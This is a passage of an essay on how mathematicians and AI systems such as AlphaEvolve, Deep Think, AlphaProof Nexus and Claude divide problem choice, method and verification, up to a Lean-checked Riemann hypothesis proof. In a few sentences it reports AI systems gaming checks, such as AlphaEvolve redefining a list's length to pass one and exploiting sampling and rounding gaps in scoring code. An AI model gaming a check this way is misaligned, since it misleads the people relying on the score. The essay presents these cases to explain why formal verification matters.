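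The mathematicians could discard a construction and start another run, but they couldn't easily know what a different method would have found. The system's choice of method can also affect later projects. ThetaEvolve and *ImprovEvolve* each set a record on a different convolution problem by refining functions that AlphaEvolve had found. These functions are highly irregular, and a search that began with a different kind of function might do better.

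## Who interpreted and proved the results

A run of AlphaEvolve gave the mathematicians a program, the object the program had produced, and a score. Someone then had to work out what the object was, whether anyone had found it before, and whether its pattern continued past the cases tested in the run. AlphaEvolve did almost none of this, and for part of it the team used two other AI systems: Deep Think, which wrote informal proofs, and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean.

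### A Kakeya set with 53 points

Georgiev and colleagues took one Kakeya set all the way from a search to a computer-checked proof. It was one of the three-dimensional sets described earlier, which must contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve worked in generalizer mode, so a program's score was the average relative size of its sets over many large primes. For primes p that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, it found a set made of three pieces. Let g = (p − 1)/4, and call a number a square if it is the square of some number modulo p, including 0. The pieces are:

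1. all points (x, y, z) for which y + z + x² + g and y − z + x² + g are both squares;
2. all points (0, y, z) for which y + z² is a square;
3. all points (0, y, 0).

School algebra is enough to see why this is a Kakeya set. Along a line in the direction (1, b, c), the two expressions in the first piece become x² + (b + c)x and x² + (b − c)x, each plus a constant that depends on where the line starts. With the right starting point, they are the perfect squares (x + (b + c)/2)² and (x + (b − c)/2)², so the whole line lies in the set. The second piece works the same way for directions (0, b, 1), and the third piece covers the one remaining direction.

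Counting the points is harder because the pieces overlap. The team gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think and asked for an explicit formula. Deep Think derived

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

and wrote an informal proof. For p = 5, we have g = 1 and the squares are 0, 1 and 4. Each of the four slices with x ≠ 0 contains nine points, one for each ordered pair of squares. In the slice x = 0 the three pieces have 9, 15 and 5 points, but only 17 of these are different. The total is 4 × 9 + 17 = 53 points out of 125, and the formula gives 31.25 + 21.875 − 0.125 = 53.

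The mathematicians compared the formula with the computed sizes for several primes. A match is good evidence for the formula but weaker evidence for the proof, since a faulty argument can still end in a correct formula. Georgiev and colleagues say only that the match gave them some confidence. To be certain, they had AlphaProof turn Deep Think's argument into a Lean proof. This worked because the argument, though long, was fairly elementary, and mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics, already contained every step it needed.

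The team reports doing this last step once. AlphaEvolve produced so many promising sets in three dimensions that checking them all by hand would have been tedious, so for the others the mathematicians relied on Deep Think's proofs and the comparison with computed sizes. They delegated much of the checking but still decided how much each result needed.

In this case the systems produced a finished proof, but people chose the problem, passed each system's output to the next and judged the result worth reporting. The proof establishes only the size of this particular set. Mathematicians had already proved that every Kakeya set in three dimensions has at least p³/(2 − 1/p)² points, which for p = 5 means at least 39. The pipeline did not address whether a set with fewer than 53 points exists.

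### Four and five dimensions

In four dimensions AlphaEvolve found a set, again for primes with remainder 1 on division by 4, of size at most

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2)),

where the last term is an error no larger than some constant times p^(3/2). Deep Think's proof explained this odd error term by connecting the set to elliptic curves, which are curves given by certain cubic equations. The number of points on such a curve modulo p lies within 2√p of p + 1, but no simple formula in p gives the exact number. For p = 101, it can be anywhere from 82 to 122.

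Both of the team's checks then failed, because the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The mathematicians had to check Deep Think's argument themselves. They did the same in five dimensions, where AlphaEvolve's set has about p⁵/16 + 47p⁴/128 + 177p³/256 points. The AI tools could therefore check their own results only where the mathematics was fairly easy, which left people to check the harder results, where a mistake was more likely.

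People also had to decide whether the result was new. Closer inspection showed that the four-dimensional set was very close to one Bukh and Chao had already published in *Sharp density bounds on the finite field Kakeya problem* (2021), a paper the team had left out of the prompt. The sets differ only in a three-dimensional part of the space, which holds about 1% of all the points when p = 101, and they are fairly similar even there. The two leading terms of their sizes are the same, so any improvement is in the p² term or below, which Bukh and Chao had not been trying to optimise.

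Something similar happened with Nikodym sets in the plane. Once AlphaEvolve had the hint about the possible size, it found a construction, and Deep Think verified it. Ferdinand Ihringer, a mathematician outside the team, then pointed out that the construction was a special case of a known one. AI also helped with the literature search, as Tao used Google's Gemini Deep Research to find some of the earlier work on these sets and then verified the references himself. But neither a correct proof nor a high score shows whether a construction is new, and in both cases a person recognised the overlap.

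### Nikodym sets in three dimensions

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets were worse than random ones, but they led to a new theorem. As in the plane, every point must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Tao's *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of who contributed what.

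AlphaEvolve proposed leaving out eight surfaces, one for each non-zero integer i from −4 to 4. Each surface consists of the points (x, y, xⁱy) with x and y non-zero. A surface has about q² points, where q is the size of the number system, so the set leaves out about 8q² points. When asked for a proof, Deep Think replaced the 4 with a parameter and gave an argument that about 2q² log q points could be left out (with natural logarithms). Its output described the argument as only heuristic.

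When the mathematicians inspected this argument, they saw that they could prove the same bound rigorously and much more simply by removing each point at random with a probability slightly below (2 log q)/q. About q² lines pass through each point, and the probability that none of a line's other points are removed is slightly above 1/q². For large q, this small margin makes it almost certain that every point still has a line with no other points removed, so a random set leaves out far more points than AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces do.

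The surfaces became useful again when people asked which kind to remove. A line meets a surface of degree D wherever a certain polynomial of degree D is zero. Heuristically, the chance that the line misses the surface equals the chance that a random shuffle of D objects leaves none of them in its original place. This is 1/2 for D = 2, 1/3 for D = 3 and about 0.368 when D is large, which is the figure Deep Think had used. The mathematicians noticed that quadratic surfaces, with D = 2, meet the fewest lines, so one could remove more of them.

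Deep Think then found a flaw in this plan. If a point lies on one of the removed quadratic surfaces, most lines through it meet that surface a second time, so few of its lines stay intact. Deep Think suggested that the method could not go beyond two surfaces. Tao got around this by putting back some randomly chosen points and adding extra lines to repair the few remaining failures. He says no AI tool suggested these changes.

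| Construction | Points left out, for large q | For q = 10,007, in multiples of q² | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces | 8q² | 8 | Suggested by numerical tests |
| Random removal | 2q² log q | 18.4 | Proved |
| Tao's mixture of random points and quadratic surfaces | 2.443q² log q | 22.5 | Proved |
| Quadratic surfaces at full strength | 2.885q² log q | 26.6 | Open conjecture |

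The figures for q = 10,007 ignore smaller terms, so they show only rough proportions. Better constructions exist when q is a perfect square or a power of a small fixed prime, so Tao's bound is new only for other values of q.

Tao wrote the final proof himself, with a simplification from the mathematician Will Sawin, and calls the earlier computer explorations "instrumental" in finding the construction. By score, AlphaEvolve did badly on this problem, because a specialist might well have tried a random set first. It contributed only an inefficient set that contained a good idea. Deep Think went further and supplied a heuristic, a mostly complete proof of the random bound and a sound objection. It was wrong about how much that objection ruled out, but Tao did not have to accept its conclusion, so he could carry on.

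### The mathematicians' mistake about polynomials

The polynomial problem in which AlphaEvolve's output contradicted the team's expectations goes back to the mathematicians de Bruin and Sharma. It compares the zeros z₁, …, zₙ of a polynomial, which must add up to zero, with its critical points ξ₁, …, ξₙ₋₁. The question is for which pairs of numbers α and β the inequality

Σ|ξ|⁴ ≤ α Σ|z|⁴ + β (Σ|z|²)²

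always holds. For degree 5, mathematicians had already proved that α = 1/5 and β = 2/25 work. The team wanted to know, among other things, how small α can be if β is zero. Since (Σ|z|²)² is never more than 5Σ|z|⁴, the β term can be absorbed into the α term, which gives α = 1/5 + 2/5 = 0.6. The team believed that this was the best possible value.

AlphaEvolve's task was to find polynomials that would rule out every smaller value, but it did not succeed. In degree 5, the polynomials that came closest had zeros in the pattern 3, 3, −2, −2, −2. The polynomial (z − 3)²(z + 2)³ has derivative 5(z − 3)(z + 2)²(z − 1), so its critical points are 3, 1, −2 and −2. Their fourth powers add up to 81 + 1 + 16 + 16 = 114, and those of the zeros add up to 210, which gives a ratio of about 0.543.

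The mathematicians overlooked that the inequality they used to get 0.6 becomes an equality only if all five zeros have the same absolute value. In the case that mattered, the zeros are real, and five real numbers of equal non-zero size cannot add up to zero. In the example, (Σ|z|²)² is 900, while 5Σ|z|⁴ is 1,050. For even degrees, equality is possible because half the zeros can be positive and half negative, all of the same size, and the numerical results agreed with the original value. The team had made a similar mistake about the smallest possible β when α is zero, expecting 0.28 for degree 5 when the value is 0.21.

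The example proves that α must be at least 0.543. Neither the example nor AlphaEvolve's failure to find a worse one proves that 0.543 is enough for every polynomial of degree 5, so Georgiev and colleagues published the new values as conjectured inequalities. A mathematician named Tang proved them after the paper's first release. AlphaEvolve supplied only the polynomials. It had no information about what the team believed, so it could not have reported an error, and only people who compared the output with their own reasoning could find one.

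### Arithmetic Kakeya and one-sided bounds

Examples can establish one side of a bound, and in the arithmetic Kakeya problem that side is quite separate from the other. The problem concerns lists of pairs of numbers (a, b) in which every pair has a different value of a − b. If a, b and a + b each take at most N different values, the list has at most N^C pairs for some exponent C, and the problem is to find the smallest C that works for every list. Lemm (2014), in *New Counterexamples for Sums-Differences*, explains that Jean Bourgain introduced problems of this type to study Kakeya sets in ordinary space. If a version with suitable extra combinations of a and b had exponent 1, the full Kakeya conjecture would follow.

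In the six pairs (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 3), (3, 0), (1, 3) and (3, 1), both a and b take the values 0, 1 and 3, the sums are 1, 3 and 4, and the six differences are all distinct. So N = 3 allows six pairs, and C must be at least log 6/log 3, or about 1.631. Lemm raised the lower bound to about 1.779 by giving the pairs unequal probabilities. *A New Record for the Katz-Tao Sum-Difference Exponent* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved Lemm's bound in the eighth decimal place.

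That improvement is negligible, but AlphaEvolve's near-optimal distributions had an interesting shape. They were discrete Gaussians, which are bell curves on the whole numbers. Tao decided that this pattern deserved a theoretical explanation, and it prompted him to write a further paper.

Better distributions can only raise the lower bound on C. Nets Katz and Tao proved the upper bound of 11/6, about 1.8333, in 1999, and the AlphaEvolve project did not change it. *A New Record for the Katz-Tao Sum-Difference Exponent* has since lowered it to about 1.8263, using a different kind of computer search that produces proofs anyone can verify exactly. The true value lies between 1.779 and 1.8263, and closing the gap will take a proof about all possible distributions, which AlphaEvolve does not provide.

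### Conjectures that survived the search

The same limit applies when AlphaEvolve looks for a counterexample and finds none. The team tried to disprove several well-known conjectures. A single counterexample would have been enough, since anyone could have checked it. A failed search shows only that these programs, scored in this way, did not find a counterexample in the time available.

For Sendov's conjecture, AlphaEvolve looked for a polynomial with a zero farther from every critical point than the conjecture allows. It found the expected polynomials, zⁿ − 1, whose zeros are all exactly the maximum allowed distance, 1, from their only critical point, 0.

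Crouzeix's conjecture is about applying a polynomial to a square matrix. It states that the norm of the resulting matrix is at most twice the polynomial's largest absolute value on the original matrix's numerical range, a region of the complex plane. Mathematicians had proved this with 1 + √2, about 2.414, in place of 2. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) reaches a ratio of 2 for the polynomial p(z) = z, because its norm is 2 and its numerical range is a disc of radius 1 centred at 0. AlphaEvolve tried matrices of various sizes and never found a ratio above 2.

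A network is bipartite if its points fall into two groups with connections only between the groups. Sidorenko's conjecture is that, among large networks with a given density of connections, a random one contains the fewest copies of any given small bipartite network. The team tested the smallest case still open, a bipartite network with five points in each group and 15 connections. At density 1/2, a random network gives a proportion of copies of 1/2¹⁵, or one in 32,768, and AlphaEvolve had to find a network with a lower proportion. It did not find one, even though the team penalised nearly uniform networks to push it towards more unusual ones.

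There have since been claimed proofs of all three conjectures. *Geometry-Guided Proof Distillation for Sendov's Conjecture* (2026) cites a computer-assisted proof of Sendov's conjecture by L. Mazur, dated 5 August 2026. It also cites Tao's explanation of the proof a week later and his Lean version. *A proof of Schmeisser's conjecture* (2026) claims to prove the stronger statement that the team had hoped to disprove. *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* (2026) reports proofs of Crouzeix's conjecture by Jin, by Lorist and Schwenninger, and by Luo.

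But *Goodman-type lower bounds for odd cycles I* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint of 23 September 2026 titled "A counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture". The claimed counterexample needs more caution than Mazur's proof, which has a Lean version. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes the manuscripts in a later release as "a form of raw research data" that outside experts still have to interpret.

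If all these claims are right, AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to several true conjectures or to a false one, Sidorenko's. The team tested Sidorenko's conjecture on only one small network. The conjecture covers all bipartite networks, so the counterexample may involve a different one, and even a proof for the tested network would have left the conjecture open.

A failed search for a counterexample can still be some evidence for a conjecture. How much depends on how likely the search was to find a counterexample if one existed, which Georgiev and colleagues do not estimate. They could have done so by running the same set-up on similar conjectures already known to be false. They also got some use from the failed searches in the Sendov group by forcing some zeros away from the edge of the disc to see what the next-best polynomials looked like, which might help someone trying to write a proof.

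### Hypercubes nobody had asked for

In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (January 2026), Ellenberg, Libedinsky and three colleagues reported a result that went well beyond the problem they had given AlphaEvolve. They were studying permutations, which are ways of ordering n objects. In the Bruhat order, one permutation lies below another if a series of swaps turns the first into the second and each swap increases the number of pairs that are out of order. The interval between two permutations contains every permutation that lies between them.

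The mathematicians asked for pairs x and y with the largest possible "d-invariant", a coefficient of a certain polynomial that a computer can calculate quickly. They already had constructions with values of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n, and wanted to know whether these were the best possible. They first used FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. One of its programs, after they adjusted it by hand, matched their value for odd n but did not beat it. They then tried AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode, gave it the known values and scored each program on all n from 10 to 50.

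For several hours the values seemed to grow like 2n. The mathematicians let the run continue overnight, and by morning the programs were producing much better values. The run tested 3,000 to 5,000 programs and would have cost about $70 in model calls at public prices. The mathematicians noticed that doubling n appeared to double the value and add the original n. Starting from 12 for n = 8, this gives 32 for n = 16 and 80 for n = 32, compared with 28 and 60 from their own construction.

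The winning program was long, and much of its code did nothing useful. It included an optimisation routine that the mathematicians think almost never ran, and a search through many constructions that always ended with the same one. They read the code, isolated the part that produced the construction and found a simple rule for n = 2ᵐ. The first permutation comes from writing each number from 0 to n − 1 in binary and reversing its digits. For n = 8, the number 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The full list is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, and the second permutation is the same list backwards.

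The mathematicians had found the same two permutations of eight objects before they used AlphaEvolve, but they did not see the binary pattern in them until a program produced it for longer lists.

The mathematicians then noticed that a related polynomial had a special form for n = 8 and n = 16, which suggested that the interval between the two permutations was a hypercube. Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for this. Each element of a hypercube of dimension k corresponds to one setting of k independent on–off switches, and one element lies below another if you can get from the first to the second by only turning switches on. The mathematicians had already suspected that large d-invariants were connected with large hypercubes, so they knew what to check. Within a few days they could explain the pattern. They proved that for n = 2ᵐ the interval is a hypercube of dimension m·2^(m−1). For n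 = 16 the dimension is 32, while an earlier general construction gives only 22.

This is a much bigger advance than most of the results on the 67 problems, since it changes the rate of growth and comes with an explanation. AlphaEvolve produced only a program for the range of n that the team tested. People found the rule, connected it to hypercubes and proved it for every power of 2. The conditions were favourable, though. Little had been written about the problem, and the mathematicians were specialists who ran AlphaEvolve inside Google DeepMind. They also credit essential contributions to Wagner, who worked on the 2025 project with three co-authors.

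Ellenberg and colleagues also learned that they could easily have missed the result. In the run's logs, they saw that some earlier programs had already used the digit-reversal rule. These programs did very badly when n was not a power of 2, so their average scores were low and the search dropped them. The largest possible d-invariant never falls as n grows, so the mathematicians could have credited each n with the best value found for any number up to n. That scoring function would have rewarded the rule the first time it appeared. AlphaEvolve later found the rule again in a program that also handled other values of n.

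### Influence and authority

All of these cases affected what people studied next, but by different amounts, judging by what the mathematicians would have done without the output. AlphaEvolve had a large influence on the permutation specialists, who already had the key example for n = 8 but had not seen its pattern. Its influence on the Nikodym work is harder to judge. Someone would probably have tried random sets eventually, but might not have thought of combining them with surfaces. Its influence on later research into four-dimensional Kakeya sets seems small, because its construction largely repeated one already published.

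In every case, people decided which question to pursue next. AlphaEvolve stopped when its run ended and could not start an investigation of its own results. Deep Think and AlphaProof worked on what people gave them. Tao chose to pursue quadratic surfaces after Deep Think had predicted that the method would soon reach its limit, and he left the strongest bound as a conjecture after several failed attempts. The mathematicians could also have ignored any of these leads and lost almost nothing, since no other work depended on following them.

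The mathematicians had this authority only over the leads that reached them. A scoring function written by people automatically discarded the first digit-reversal programs, and the mathematicians learned of this only because they later searched the logs. Someone also has to recognise the leads that survive the search. A person who did not know the Bruhat order would have seen only a good score and several pages of untidy code in the results of the overnight run.

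People then extended this work. *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026), which credits Ellenberg and colleagues as its inspiration, gives a new proof that the intervals are hypercubes and studies the geometric spaces attached to them. By that stage the research concerned a theorem and its consequences and no longer used AlphaEvolve's score.

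## Who makes these decisions in later AI mathematics systems

The later project most like the 2025 one also used AlphaEvolve. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, March 2026) reported better lower bounds for nine Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(s, t) is the smallest n for which every network of n points must contain either s points that are all connected to one another or t points with no connections between them. A ring of five points contains neither three points that are all connected to one another nor three with no connections between them, so R(3, 3) is at least 6. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's lower bound of 237 for R(4, 20) requires a network of 236 points with no such group of four connected points or 20 unconnected ones. Those 236 points contain about 5 × 10²⁸ groups of 20, and an exact check has to rule out every one, though a good algorithm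 doesn't test them one at a time.

People chose the classic small Ramsey numbers, and AlphaEvolve wrote the search algorithms. Nagda and colleagues say that nearly all earlier bounds for these numbers came from specialized algorithms that each produced a few results, whereas AlphaEvolve wrote the algorithms for all of their new bounds. It also recovered the lower bound for every Ramsey number whose exact value is known. The gains were again modest. Five of the nine bounds rose by 1, and the largest increase was 6. In August, *Ramsey number R(4, 20) ≥ 252* (2026) raised AlphaEvolve's bound by 15.

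Other systems write proofs, so unlike AlphaEvolve, they can address statements about all possible examples. People have had to define success differently for these systems.

### From single problems to lists

Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent built on Deep Think, works on one question at a time. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a researcher poses a problem in ordinary language and the agent then repeatedly writes a proof, looks for errors and corrects them.

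*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (9%). The cost was a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem. If failures cost as much as successes, at $300 each, the whole Erdős list cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each problem solved.

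In 2025 the four mathematicians had to accept each problem before a run could begin. With a list of 353 problems, people can decide once to run them all. People still made some individual choices. Aarhus University says its mathematician Gergely Bérczi, a co-author of the Nexus paper, identified suitable problems for the system.

The people who wrote problem statements in Lean also narrowed the choice before Nexus started, since all 353 problems already had such statements. According to iXBT's *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), the system's successes cluster in fields where Lean's library is well developed. The need for a formal library rules out a different part of mathematics than AlphaEvolve's need for a gradual score, which had ruled out much of the subject.

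According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest mathematical successes have been on Erdős's problems. But results on them vary with who chooses the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, had picked for interest and difficulty. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the others scored zero.

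### Lean in place of a scoring function

In Nexus, an agent starts from a formal statement and tries to write a proof of it in Lean. Lean checks each step and returns an error message where one fails. The agent revises the proof and tries again, and only a complete proof counts.

This rules out most of the exploits that troubled the 2025 team. In the team's first problem, AlphaEvolve could propose a function that behaved wildly between the points the code sampled. An agent working in Lean would have to prove a statement about the exact integrals, so it could not exploit those gaps. It could not exploit rounding errors either, because a proof that two distances are equal must show they are exactly equal.

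The drawback is that Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so a nearly finished proof fails, just as an arrangement of cylinders that almost touched scored zero under the cruder of the scores described earlier. Nexus therefore needs another way to tell which failed proofs are promising. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes AI agents that rate unfinished proofs so that the search can build on the better ones. A poor rating can waste money or lead the search to neglect a good idea, but Lean will still reject a false proof.

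A simpler agent that only alternates between writing and checking also proved the nine Erdős results, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. According to iXBT, the comparison used the nine problems Nexus had already solved. Nexus's extra components therefore weren't essential for those problems, but the simpler agent might have done worse, or found different solutions, on the full list.

Aletheia does not have this protection while it works. Its verifier is a language model that reads proofs in ordinary language and can miss gaps, as human referees can. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving four Erdős problems autonomously and a more general version of one with human collaboration. Aletheia also solved six of the ten questions in FirstProof, a set of research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet released.

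A formal check can come later. One of Aletheia's four problems, number 1051, concerns sums of the form

Σ 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁).

The result is that such a sum is irrational if the whole numbers aₙ grow fast enough. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a separate AI system that turned a paper containing this result into a Lean proof of 8,513 lines, with 111 lemmas and theorems. The target statement came in a separate file, which prevented the system from replacing the theorem with an easier one without detection.

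### Misstated problems

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person who copies a conjecture into Lean can easily change its meaning. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2", the statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. An agent could disprove it in a few lines and Lean would rightly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. Some of Lean's conventions also make mistakes easier. For example, its usual subtraction for non-negative whole numbers gives 0 for 3 − 5, so a formula copied directly from a paper may mean something different in Lean.

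*h1* (2026) reports eight results by another AI proof system on targets from Formal Conjectures, a library of open problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. For two of them, conjectures 100 and 314 from the collection Written on the Wall II, the system proved corrected statements because the versions in the library were wrong. Two out of eight is a worrying proportion, but these are all targets the system solved, and errors may be more or less common in the rest of the library.

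*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the library, treats this as a problem of fidelity to the source. A proof of a misstated conjecture is still valid, but it proves a different statement. AI can help find such errors. iXBT reports that Nexus exposed mistakes in formal versions of statements from the literature. An unexpectedly short proof can be a warning, much as an impossible score was for the AlphaEvolve team.

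People also have to decide which version of a question to pose. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 conjectures in their benchmark from the Formal Conjectures library, and Bloom chose which version to use when it had several. An automated translation pipeline produced the other 18.

The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how few colours are enough to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, but models in the benchmark had to prove or disprove a statement, so Adamczewski and Bloom wrote a separate conjecture for each value. A model that ruled out 5 would get credit for resolving a conjecture, although mathematicians would still not know whether the answer was 6 or 7.

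Writing a formal statement therefore serves much the same purpose as writing a scoring function did in 2025, when a flawed function could reward thousands of bad candidates before anyone looked. But a formal statement is usually short enough for several experts to read closely. Other people can also reuse it, and a flawed statement can be corrected once for everyone who uses the library.

### How much people steer

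*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google workbench that keeps mathematicians involved throughout, as they direct AI agents that search the literature, run computations and attempt proofs. In early tests, it helped researchers solve open problems and find references they had overlooked. Daniel Zheng helped with the literature-search pipeline in the 2025 project, and Bogdan Georgiev co-wrote both papers.

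The same system scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard problems, which was a record at the time. It could evidently do much mathematics without a specialist suggesting each step. Its developers still built it around the mathematician, because they wanted to support how mathematicians explore a subject and change their minds. This fits the view that people may keep some decisions because they want to make them, though the system also failed on more than half of the problems, which left plenty of room for human help.

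*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement in Banach space theory, a part of analysis that studies spaces of functions and sequences. The models produced the mathematical content of the proofs, and could return to a problem and draw on earlier attempts. No mathematician supplied the next lemma or chose how to use each partial result.

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), about a theorem on plasmas, makes a broader claim. Deep Think wrote the original proof, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, helped turn it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The paper concludes that AI can now complete the full loop of research "with the human acting as verifier rather than creator". One theorem is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, and the paper's title calls the work semi-autonomous. But the project does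 show how little a person may need to contribute to the proof itself.

In very large projects, AI agents have also chosen what to do next, at least within a fixed goal. The company Axiom Math had agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,650 pages, into Lean. A staff member told Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, that people gave the agents a loose structure and the agents found their own tasks. Anthropic's Claude similarly spent 11 days translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that its agents proved about 30,300 smaller theorems and used 29,500 of them, with only occasional high-level guidance from people. People chose the text in both projects, but no person could have picked the Fermat project's tens of thousands of subtasks in 11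 days.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, have real part 1/2. This would make the primes about as evenly spread as they can be. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

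Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many the proof needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me". He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. This is Alpöge's own account of the collaboration.

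The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in it. Their statement explains four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the library without errors.
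3. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third checks guard against a misstated problem. The fourth guards against flaws in Lean, which relies on a small program called the kernel to check proofs. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, but separately written kernels are unlikely to share one. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

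The communities also tested an exported copy of the proof, because a Lean file can contain code that runs on the checker's computer, and such code could not affect the copy. They had no evidence of an attack, but AlphaEvolve once produced a list with a redefined length to pass a check, which shows why somebody might worry.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran his own tests. The unwire.hk article *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Those theorems include a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but the communities' certificate covers only the original version.

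People therefore have very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, but so far they have little understanding of why. The Fields Medalist James Maynard, quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He said that no human yet fully understands it. Mathematicians normally also get methods from a proof that they can try on other problems. Until people have worked out the ideas in this one, they will find it hard to use its argument to choose the next question, and may have to ask an AI system what it contains.

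Alpöge decided to publish after consulting Anthropic's leadership. People will also decide whether the result earns the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 4 December, Forshaw (2026) reported in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute had not decided how to treat the proof.

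### The cases compared

| Case | Who chose the problem | What counted as success | Who chose the method | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 67 problems | The four mathematicians, once at an AI tool's suggestion | A score, usually from code the team wrote | People chose the mode and gave hints; AlphaEvolve wrote the search | People, often with Deep Think and once with AlphaProof |
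| AlphaEvolve, Ramsey numbers | The researchers | A network with no forbidden group | AlphaEvolve wrote the search algorithms | Open to anyone with a suitable program |
| Aletheia | A researcher | Approval by an AI verifier | The agent, with human help on one Erdős problem | LeanMarathon and Lean, for problem 1051 |
| AlphaProof Nexus | People, mostly in long lists | A complete Lean proof | The agents | Lean, then mathematicians |
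| AI co-mathematician | The mathematician using it | The mathematician's own aims | Mathematician and agents together | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | A proof of Mathlib's statement | Alpöge set the direction; Claude supplied crucial steps | Lean, with the Lean and Mathlib communities |

People have handed over the choice of search method more than any other decision. In 2025 they chose between AlphaEvolve's two modes and often supplied the key hint, while Nexus and the models in the Banach space project could find whole proofs without such help. People have also handed over the checking of individual steps, but mostly to Lean, whose rules are fixed and open to inspection, so they have not had to trust one language model's judgment of another's work.

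People still chose the goals and decided what to publish, and they usually set the limits, such as the $300 budget in Bloom's benchmark. They also kept most of the responsibility for what a formal statement means, although AI now drafts some of the statements. People's role in interpreting results varied more. Bérczi validated Nexus's solutions and helped write readable versions, and The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress* quotes the Nexus researchers as saying that even failed proof attempts improved their collaborators' understanding, but Alpöge published before he understood the whole argument.

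OpenAI's work is hard to add to this table. In May 2026 the company announced that a model had disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points in the plane, and it had mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers review the result. In October it released manuscripts, 719 by Mehta's count, from a model it had not made public. Many came with Lean proofs, but a finished proof doesn't show who chose the problem or how much advice the model received.

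Tao criticised announcements of this kind in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's summary, he said that companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the costs, and don't make clear how far mathematicians guided the work or how much of a solution was already in the literature. The Nexus paper avoids the first fault by reporting how many problems were attempted, so readers can work out a success rate, which they couldn't do from a count of manuscripts alone.

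The size of OpenAI's release also affects who decides what to study. An expert who spent a week on each of the 719 manuscripts would need almost 14 years to read them all. Mathematicians will have to read selectively, and if they let an AI system rank the manuscripts, the system will influence which results people try to understand.

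## How far one case supports the AI services model

The argument from the AlphaEvolve project to Drexler's services model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The mathematicians held the strategic decisions. They settled which problems to run, what counted as success, when to stop and what to do with the results.
2. AlphaEvolve did work that experts respect.
3. So people can have useful, highly capable AI as a service under human direction.

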